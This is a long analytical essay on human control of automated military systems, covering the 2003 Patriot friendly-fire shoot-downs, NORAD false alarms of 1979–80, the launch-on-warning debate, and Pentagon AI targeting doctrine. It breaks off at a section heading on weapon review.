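In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories about organisations that handle dangerous technology. According to high-reliability theory, such organisations can avoid almost all serious accidents if their leaders put safety first, give people close to the work the power to act, and train them constantly. They also need redundancy, so that one person or device can catch another's mistake. According to normal accident theory, which comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, some accidents will happen however careful the managers are if the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and trouble in one part spreads quickly to the next. On this view, redundancy may even make these systems less safe, because it adds complexity and gives operators false confidence.

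The theories also differ on learning. If high-reliability theory is right, a serious failure or a near miss should change daily routine wherever leaders care enough about safety. On Sagan's reading of normal accident theory, many things can prevent this. The causes of an accident are usually ambiguous, so each office can favour the explanation that suits it. People who fear punishment report less, and secrecy keeps one unit's experience from reaching another. Sagan studied close calls in the American nuclear forces and concluded that they fitted normal accident theory better.

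### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

The Patriot air defence system has two modes, described in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on such systems for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop"). The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step, and the apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on automatic mode.

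Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles, and its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft through IFF ("identification friend or foe"), an exchange of coded radio signals, and got no answer. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

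The crew could see very little of what an air-traffic controller would have seen. MIT Technology Review explained that Patriot's computers display their conclusions as icons on a screen. This battery had little else to check them against. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two relevant kinds of IFF. The other kind worked on the ground but not in the Tornado, probably because of a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had, so a descending jet could match it.

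The RAF board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

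Commanders responded within days by having units keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This was meant to give people a chance to check the target again. On 2 April, according to Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which uses its own radar in the last part of its flight, homed in on a Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

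The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a somewhat different version from US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery also took the jet for a missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to give an order to fire, but in both a safeguard contributed to the death. In Hawley's account, the standby rule turned an order to prepare into an order to shoot. In Central Command's, three groups of operators seemed to confirm the threat independently, although they depended on the same kind of equipment. Normal accident theory predicts this sort of trouble with redundancy.

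### What the investigators recommended

The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, from the Patriot's classification criteria to the Tornado's faulty IFF, and made twelve recommendations. It asked for research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and for closer co-ordination between airspace planners and the people who ran operations in that airspace. It could not order changes to an American weapon, so it could only send the Americans its full report and ask British liaison officers at Central Command to follow up on the American response.

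The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the US defence secretary, named three shortfalls. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very badly, air-defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky, and Patriot's largely automatic way of operating did not suit the war. The panel wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley's 2007 report also quotes a recommendation that crews practise on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on.

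The panel supported its case with some simple numbers. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile. About 60 Patriot units were in the region. If every unit could have observed every flight, there would have been roughly

41,000 × 60 ≈ 2.5 million

chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. An error rate of one in a million would then produce two or three mistakes. No battery could see the whole region, so the true number of chances was smaller, but the calculation shows why a very reliable classifier may still kill friendly pilots. It also shows why crews trained to trust the computer were badly prepared for a war in which almost everything in the air was on their own side.

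Hawley's team began its work in 2004 for Major General Michael Vane, who had asked how anyone could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The team briefed him that October and recommended that the Army reconsider the roles of the automation and its operators, so that soldiers would actually make the firing decisions, and that it develop crews with much more expertise. The Army's own board of inquiry had similarly criticised the training for rewarding rote drills over judgement.

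### What changed, and what did not

| Problem in 2003 | Change | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries could fire in self-defence on their own authority | After the second shoot-down, the Air Force took away all authority to fire without its permission | The Air Force still held that authority in 2017 |
| Batteries had a poor picture of the airspace | By December 2004 the Army had begun adding satellite radio at battalion headquarters; it later tested a new centre there to control firing | By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions |
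| The computer misclassified aircraft | The Army had improved the software by December 2004 and tested a larger upgrade in 2006 | Friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still common in the 2006 test |
| Crews trusted the computer without question | Instructors now use incidents like those of 2003 and teach crews to query the computer's conclusions | Most of this was an addition to the old courses |
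| Crews had too little training and experience | Hawley's team helped demonstrate new training methods in one battalion | In 2017 training was not much longer, and operators still left before they were fully proficient |

*Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, a U.S. Army statement of December 2004, is the source for the early equipment changes, and Hawley's two reports are the source for most of the rest. Hawley has been close to the system for decades and had recommended several of the changes himself, so he may be quicker than others to notice what the Army left undone. But he also credited the Army with accepting that the system could be wrong, which he thought was the most important change.

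The Air Force's decision took effect fastest and had the clearest result, since Patriot fired no more missiles in that war. However, it took the decision to fire away from Patriot crews without teaching them anything. It might have been disastrous if Iraq had fired more ballistic missiles, because crews would often have had too little time to ask permission. The changes to radios and software came next. The Army was slowest to make training longer and harder and to keep operators in the job for more years, which would have made them better at questioning the computer.

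### Why the training stayed much the same

The Army was slow to change even though it knew about the problem. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army against its growing use of automatic mode, and he tried without success to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. After the shoot-downs, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything. The Army did not publish a version of it until March 2005, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). Officials could also see the problem without that paper. By July 2003, the Army had acknowledged in a briefing that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let operators' other skills deteriorate, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

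Part of the explanation is administrative. If an operational test reveals an equipment fault, the programme manager must produce a "get well" plan before the Army will release the system, and an independent evaluator monitors its progress. If the same test shows that crews lack the skill to use the equipment, the evaluator can tell the commands responsible for training, but they do not have to reply. In 2006 the evaluators concluded that the upgraded Patriot demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. The request to release the upgrade mostly ignored this finding. Hawley recalls enormous pressure to approve it on the promise that somebody would fix the problems later, although the Army had not yet acted on similar problems from earlier tests and from the war. His account suggests that the fixes lacked an owner and a deadline, which Hegseth's rule requires for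 every approval hurdle.

The way officers judged readiness also protected the old routine. Crews practised set procedures and their superiors certified them once they could perform these correctly, so a crew could look ready for combat without having learned when to doubt the computer. Many of the training problems described in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reappeared while a unit prepared for the 2006 test. The unit completed its training events but did not reach the required level of skill, and the testers rewrote some of the test to work around its weaknesses. Such changes keep a test from failing, but they also remove the difficult situations that would show whether the human safeguard works. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, had specified in its fiscal 2005 report that battalion-level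 tests needed realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

Units lose much of what their crews learn when people rotate to other jobs. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in missile control positions and move them to other work before they had mastered the job. After the 1991 war, it had reduced its crews' experience and training on the common but mistaken assumption that a more automated system needs less skilled operators. The job had become harder. An operator who spends most of a shift watching a screen must still understand the system well enough to know within seconds when it is wrong.

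The promotion system probably adds to the problem, although the evidence is indirect. A commander who replaced drills with difficult and unpredictable exercises might certify fewer crews during a short tour, and the benefit would go to a successor. Superiors may instead reward commitment to a failing system, as with the Army squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to a helicopter-and-drone pairing that was failing.

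Blame can also end an inquiry too soon. Punishment may be deserved, but it doesn't help the next crew if the training course stays the same. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the shot at the F/A-18. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army taught them, and Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. The penalties were harsher after American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The War Zone's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* reports that investigators found both human and technical failures, but that the Air Force disqualified the two pilots from flying for three years and three members of a radar aircraft's crew received similar punishments.

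Blaming the machine has a similar effect. Central Command's officials attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed IFF, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The IFF had failed, but a reader who took that as the whole explanation would repair the transponder without changing the crew's training. Patriot's developers likewise kept seeking technical fixes for misclassification and assumed that operators would catch the remaining errors, but never tested whether they could. In Britain, however, the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Scott McCarthy's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took the same approach, using a method that looks for weak controls throughout a system instead of a single broken part or careless person.

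The Patriot record does not clearly favor either of Sagan's two theories. Hawley calls the shoot-downs normal accidents in Perrow's sense, and Sagan would have expected the slow, selective response that followed. But Hawley also argues that Patriot units never met the conditions for high reliability, so their failure to learn does not show that those conditions are ineffective. His 1992 warning also weakens the case that the accidents were inevitable. Nobody could have foreseen the exact combination of a dead transponder and a missing set of codes, but he foresaw that badly prepared crews would trust the automatic mode too much, and the Army could have acted on that.

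### Whether cautious officers are allies of reform

Military training might be easier to change if officers distrusted automation. For *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), the US Army officer and scholar Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Navy war colleges in October 2023. He randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups read about an AI system that supported either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a baseline version that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. The officers then rated their trust in the system and their support for it from one to five.

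The officers trusted and supported strategic AI under machine oversight least, with trust 18.8 per cent and support 18.3 per cent below the baseline. When people oversaw the strategic system, trust fell by 10.5 per cent. But the officers gave the most support to AI that made battlefield decisions under machine oversight. Support for that system differed from the baseline by about 6.5 per cent, and the officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that go against their own preferences.

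Because the officers were randomly assigned to scenarios, differences between groups can reasonably be attributed to the scenarios. But Lushenko calls the officers a convenience sample, so they may not be representative of the armed forces. He deliberately included many mid-career and senior officers, whom he expected to be more sceptical than their juniors. The gap between support and trust may reflect a sense of obligation or, less troublingly, a sensible wish to see a tool developed before trusting it in battle. Either way, officers' stated distrust does not reliably predict what they will resist. On these results, reformers might find military allies for rules about escalation and strategy, but fewer for rules that slow battlefield strikes, which most proposals about AI targeting concern.

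Some officers do argue that a human should make the decision to kill. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Modern War Institute at West Point, 2026), Ray Ramos describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of Army Rangers. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gunners reported movement. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor reports and pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it make the decision. He argues that soldiers in close ground combat must infer intentions from context, which a machine that compares images with learned patterns cannot do.

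The officer's story could support the opposite conclusion, since he was capable and had good information but still made the wrong decision. But it does show why he wants to keep a person who can recognise a mistake and answer for it, as he did at once to his commander. His argument is weaker where he makes an exception for structured airspace, in which he allows that autonomous weapons may work because the sky is less cluttered than a street. The two aircraft that Patriot mistakenly shot down were flying in organised military airspace, and one of them, the Tornado, was following the published procedure for returning to its base. Hawley describes the airspace that Patriot defends as cluttered and ambiguous. Soldiers' caution is most useful about the kind of fighting they know, and they may not extend it to weapons that other soldiers use.

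### Failures that do change routines

Armed forces can learn quickly when a failure is visible, keeps happening and hurts the unit that has to change. The RAF had lost two people, partly because a Tornado crew could not tell that its IFF had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command therefore went beyond the inquiry's recommendations. He asked that every aircraft exchange a positive IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. By May 2004, fourteen months after the deaths, the RAF was carrying out both changes.

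The same IFF system was known to perform poorly before the war. The Defense Science Board noted that the problem had appeared in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve and money to fix it thoroughly. In an exercise, a misidentified pilot still lands safely. The fault was therefore visible and repeated, but its consequences were too minor to make anyone act until pilots died. The Air Force's response fits the same pattern, since it was responsible for aircraft in Patriot's range and took control of the missiles at once. The Patriot crews who fired had lost nobody, and their routine changed least.

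This is discouraging for rules about AI targeting, because a wrong recommendation from a decision-support system will usually harm strangers on the ground. They have no service to demand a cockpit warning on their behalf and depend on investigations of civilian harm. Their deaths may also be hard to trace to the software or to the officer who accepted its advice. However, organisations can sometimes learn from mistakes that endanger only other people. Hawley's examples of high-reliability organisations include nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where a mistake can kill the crew, but also air-traffic control centres, where the controllers are in no danger. A collision between airliners is impossible to hide, and outsiders will demand an explanation. Legislators have proposed a repository of AI incidents that might make military failures somewhat more visible, but the Army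 already had a clear warning about Patriot in its files in 1992, and nobody was required to respond to it.

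## The operational case against slower decisions

Officers who resist slower decisions often do so because they expect delay to get their own people killed. In 2003, a Patriot crew had between a few seconds and a minute to identify an object from a symbol on its screen. If the object had been a missile aimed at the crew's radar, a rule requiring them to consult headquarters first could have gotten everyone at the site killed.

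The theory behind this worry comes from John Boyd, an Air Force colonel who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster has an advantage, as Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. If one side takes ten minutes over each decision and its enemy takes two, the slower side will keep responding to a situation that has already changed.

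Commanders have other objections. A rule binds only the country that adopts it, and that country can hardly inspect a rival's software to check whether it waits for a person. Requiring a second person's approval depends on a working communications link to that person, which a competent enemy will attack first. General Lemnitzer used this argument against coded locks in 1962. No rule can cover every situation, so commanders also want discretion to depart from the rules. Finally, a visible delay may weaken deterrence, because an enemy who knows that Washington needs an hour to respond can plan to finish an attack within that hour.

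Some of these claims rest on evidence. Physics determines missile flight times, and communications do fail in war, as they did for the Patriot battery that could reach headquarters only through its neighbour's radio. Pilots have described waiting up to an hour for clearance to fire in Afghanistan. But the claim that a rival would exploit American restraint rather than match it is a forecast. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that governments may refuse to regulate themselves for fear of losing an advantage. They add that policymakers who do not know what AI weapons can do may overestimate them to avoid investing too little. The forecast could still be right, and a government that waited for proof might get it too late. All of these objections have come up in the dispute,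 which began in the 1950s, over whether to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack.

### Thirty minutes

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. Officials often call it launch under attack, though some officers have reserved that term for a launch that waits for further confirmation. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Reformers have mostly campaigned for de-alerting, which means making missiles physically slower to launch, for instance by storing the warheads elsewhere, so that nobody can fire them in response to a warning alone.

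Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in an article for the Arms Control Association that a missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from the other side of the world, and about 15 from a submarine offshore. The table condenses his later timetable of how an American president would spend the 30 minutes, from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019).

| Minutes after a Russian launch | What happens |
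|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way |
| 4 to 9 | Staff notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command describes the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars pick up the missiles |
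| 17 to 17.5 | The president gives an order and proves his identity with a code |
| 18 to 22 | The Pentagon sends the order, and crews authenticate it and send the launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

On this timetable the president has about seven minutes to deliberate, or eight including the briefing. Other estimates are close. The Japan Times (2017) quotes Blair as allowing at most ten minutes, and President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, estimated three to seven. Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* puts the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. Subtracting those times from 30 minutes leaves 28 and 18 minutes for the warning crews and the president together.

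Even the time needed for the technical steps is uncertain. An old study by the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas allowed eleven minutes for crews to receive, check and carry out the order, while Blair said they would need three at most. The two figures differ by eight minutes, which is longer than the president's whole deliberation.

The timetable leaves no spare time, so a rule that added five minutes of consultation would make a launch on warning impossible. The timetable also covers only the slower missiles. If a submarine fired from 15 minutes away, its warheads would land while the president was still deliberating. The retired general Michael Hayden, quoted in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate. Congress has considered a ban on nuclear launches initiated by AI, and Presidents Biden and Xi have agreed that people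 should control the decision, but neither measure would give a leader more time to decide.

### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters that watches for attacks, showed a full-scale Soviet strike. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) recounts that the same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and in two Pentagon command centres, so it did not look like a local fault. Test software that simulated an attack had got into the live system. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive, includes a secret protest from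 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who called the alert "fraught with a tremendous danger".

The next serious alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated it and describe it in detail in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD said by telephone that it had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

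Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different data. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in equipment that prepared NORAD's messages. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent out messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

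On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced it. Engineers had added a program to detect the error, but according to a declassified account of the June alarms, the program did not detect it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him to report 2,200 incoming missiles, and Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other sensors showed nothing. The former defence secretary Robert Gates dated this call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely, because a later posting by the National Security Archive gives the number on the November screens as 1,400, and 2,200 looks like the output of a faulty chip that wrote twos.

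Both sides in the debate can use this record. Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war, and their figures support them. In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America. They moved to the next level, which brings in senior commanders, only four times, and never convened the last, which includes the president. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that another malfunction might well cause another alarm, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable step.

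Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that officers might have reacted more strongly if the fault had coincided with a Soviet missile test or occurred during a crisis. The first possibility was plausible, since one of the four higher-level conferences, in March 1980, concerned a real Soviet training launch whose early path seemed to point at the United States. The safeguard also needed time, and it worked partly because the false data were confused, whereas the false alarm of November 1979 looked much more like a real attack.

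### What the engineers repaired

NORAD corrected the immediate faults quickly. It stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages, added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the incoming data, and gave its own commanders a screen showing what it was sending to others, which they previously could not see. Duty officers at Strategic Air Command had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Now, under most conditions, they first had to check NORAD's data against the sensors. This small reform of human control succeeded in an organisation that valued speed above almost everything. It added a few moments to the decision and protected the bombers from needless alerts.

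The Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million to keep test data out of the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. But the main computers, which GAO had judged inadequate in 1978, were due to stay in use until the late 1980s, and the command centre still lacked an uninterruptible power supply. GAO later testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that the power supply would not arrive until November 1985, that incompatible computers remained in use, and that false warnings had not stopped.

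Planners kept launch under attack, the option that made false warnings so dangerous. They had added it to the nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979, less than six weeks before the November alarm (National Security Archive, 2019). Odom asked for its removal that autumn. He thought the warning system was too unreliable, and he pointed out that the plan aimed the missiles at Soviet silos that would already be empty. His memo probably went no further than Brzezinski. In the 1980s, after the alarms, planners extended the option from land-based missiles to bombers and submarines.

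### Silos, submarines and the order to fire

Defenders of launch on warning argue that land-based missiles are vulnerable because their silos cannot move and Russian planners know where each one is. If Soviet missiles became accurate enough to destroy the silos, a president who waited might lose most of the land-based force. An attacker would hit empty silos and still face retaliation if the American missiles could launch in time. Harold Brown made this argument in 1970, seven years before he became defence secretary. He thought that the mere ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack "relatively risky and unattractive".

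Critics of de-alerting also fear what would happen if a crisis began after both countries had de-alerted. Each would want to put its warheads back and would see the other doing the same. The side that finished first could strike while the other was still loading, so a measure meant to buy time would give both sides reason to race. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, describes how a "deterrence-focused counter-narrative" of this general kind developed in response to the reformers. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* treats the choice as a trade-off between different kinds of risk, which is fairer than calling either side reckless.

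Much of the defenders' case depends on forecasts. In 1971 the Pentagon expected Soviet missiles to threaten American missile silos by the middle of the decade, while the intelligence agencies expected the threat to come later. American intelligence later reported that as much as 70 per cent of the Soviet land-based force could launch in about three minutes. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on those forces, thinks the missiles that made this possible may not have entered service until the early 1980s. The prospect of a race to put missiles back on alert is also still hypothetical.

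Blair (2007) argued that de-alerting would make a mistaken launch extremely unlikely and also protect the missiles against terrorists. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) cited past false warnings as evidence of the danger and added that a crisis would put even more pressure on leaders. Reformers reply to the argument about silos that the country does not depend on them. In Blair's timetable, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after the first warheads have landed. The submarines are hard to find and can wait. They also reduce the danger of a re-alerting race, because finishing first gains little if the enemy's submarines can still retaliate.

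But submarines need an order to launch, and an attack on Washington might kill the president before he gave one. Blair himself wrote of the "acute vulnerability" of the nuclear command system. This is a better argument for speed than the silos are, though it does not show that launch on warning would work. When Pentagon analysts tested the option in 1981, one scenario allowed 3.5 minutes between the appearance of the first submarine missile and attacks on the command system. No combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough. Launch on warning was therefore least likely to work against a fast attack on the command system, which is when the president would most need it. A command system that could survive such an attack would help in that case and would also let the president wait before deciding.

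Speed on one side can also lead the other side to automate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter largely because it feared that an American strike would destroy its leadership. If contact with the leaders was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missile force. People who argue from rivalry usually consider what an enemy would do if America slowed down, and leave out how an enemy might react to the fear of a fast attack.

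### Why presidents kept the option

Launch on warning once had powerful opponents. Robert McNamara reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never do it while he was defence secretary. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command considered it the best military response to one kind of Soviet attack but "politically unacceptable". The following year the Nixon White House prepared to publicly denounce the idea as dangerous and irresponsible, because half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false. Better satellites weakened that objection, and fear grew that the missile silos were vulnerable. By 1979 Defence Secretary Harold Brown had accepted the option, but only as an "interim measure".

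In a 2000 campaign speech quoted by the National Security Archive, George W. Bush called the ability to launch missiles within minutes an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation", but he kept that ability as president. Barack Obama's 2013 guidance on nuclear planning called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but he too left the missiles ready to fire. William Burr, who edited the Archive's collection, suggests that both men may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

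Congress also became more cautious. In 2018 the House of Representatives wanted a study of the benefits and risks of reducing the role of launch under attack. After bargaining with the Senate, the final law left out launch under attack and asked for a study of ways to give the president more time. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) wrote the resulting study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. They accepted that a short deadline raises the risk of miscalculation, and recommended better-trained advisers, better warning, and forces and communications more likely to survive an attack. They also considered giving up prompt launch but rejected it because rivals would learn that the option had gone.

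The report by Chambers and colleagues contains the reformers' main premise, that American nuclear forces are highly survivable and that such forces make it less urgent to fire. However, their case for prompt use covered not only saving the silos but also strikes meant to destroy an enemy's remaining weapons or to discourage further attacks after a first exchange. Some decisions about those strikes could take hours or days. A reformer could accept many of these uses and still want to end launches based only on a warning.

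A president also gives up very little by keeping the option. He can privately intend never to use it, whereas renouncing it would be a visible concession in return for a lower chance of a disaster that might never happen. President Reagan's directive on nuclear war planning took this middle course. It made it American policy to leave Soviet planners uncertain about launch on warning, but not "to rely on" it in an irrevocable manner. Maintaining that uncertainty requires missiles on alert and crews who practise firing them. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. The danger from a false alarm therefore remains even under a president who would never act on one.

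This kind of deterrence also suits secrecy, because it worked best if Moscow suspected that the option existed and the American public did not think about it much. In 1975, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, recommended that the United States develop the capability without declaring it as policy, since critics would attack it as dangerous. The Air Force later planned to demonstrate it by launching a missile in response to a satellite warning. A supporter in the Pentagon worried about "emotional responses in Congress", and the deputy defence secretary cancelled the test.

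### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The same arguments about speed and rivals now support faster conventional strikes. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The new edition is unclassified but unpublished, so the latest one the public can read is from 2018. Bloomberg News reviewed the new edition and reported on it in June.

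A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It describes a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would loosen control by moving the person from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The first reason can be tested against particular kinds of combat. The second is a forecast about rivals, and the word "may" suggests that it was intended as one.

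The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply those guidelines. It says forces must avoid depending too much on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But the promise of a human in the loop covers only "critical" decisions, and outsiders cannot check whether or how the doctrine defines them. The Joint Staff said the changes came from a process lasting several years, so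 the war with Iran may have influenced them less than the timing suggests.

### Which decisions need machine speed

The case for automation is strongest in missile defence. An interceptor launched too late will miss, which endangers the people the system protects. Even there, the need for speed depends on the threat. In 2003, Patriot crews had to fire quickly at ballistic missiles, but a short wait would probably have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down by mistake.

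If a mobile launcher stops for ten minutes, a person has time to decide whether to strike, though perhaps not to get confirmation from a distant headquarters. Planned strikes on fixed targets allow more time. Staffs may work on them for days, and a building will still be there after a second check. In February 2026 an American strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. Bloomberg gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Iranian state media, cited by Lyngaas, put the number at 168 or more. Members of Congress have asked whether AI contributed, and neither report establishes that it did. But the school and the base were both fixed sites, so a careful check before the attack would presumably have hindered the operation little.

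The speed argument also tends to confuse the time spent on each target with the number of targets a force can handle. Suppose that a person had to spend ten minutes checking each of the 5,000 targets that Maven can reportedly process in a day. The checks would take

5,000 × 10 = 50,000 minutes ≈ 833 hours

or the work of about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. Each target would wait ten minutes longer, but with enough staff the force could still process 5,000 a day. For most planned strikes, then, the rule would cost people and money more than it would cost speed. A commander who lacks those people will still experience it as a delay.

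There is much less evidence that faster decisions are better. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has praised Maven for replacing eight or nine separate systems between which staff moved detections by hand. This saves staff work, and less copying may also mean fewer mistakes. But his praise and the daily totals are about how much work the software gets through, not how often the targets are correct or whether commanders who decide in two minutes make fewer errors than those who take twenty. To find out, the Pentagon would have to compare the time spent reviewing strikes with their results, including civilian deaths, and account for urgent strikes often being harder.

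The law does little to slow commanders down. It makes them responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in reaching those decisions. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that the question is how fast one chooses "to run with scissors", or can risk not doing so. Critics warned at a hearing in Washington in September that AI may pick targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

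Software could also make the checking faster. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Under the new doctrine, AI is also expected to check whether data from several sensors agree. A staff that saves an hour finding a target could spend ten minutes of it verifying that target, or use the whole hour to find more. Under the April text, commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of their operations.

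## What the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons requires, and what it leaves out

Checking a target during a battle delays the commander, but officials can review a weapon years earlier without delaying anyone's shot. The Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons this way under *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive bans no particular weapon. Its strongest safeguard is the senior review, in which top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before units receive them.

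### Which weapons need approval

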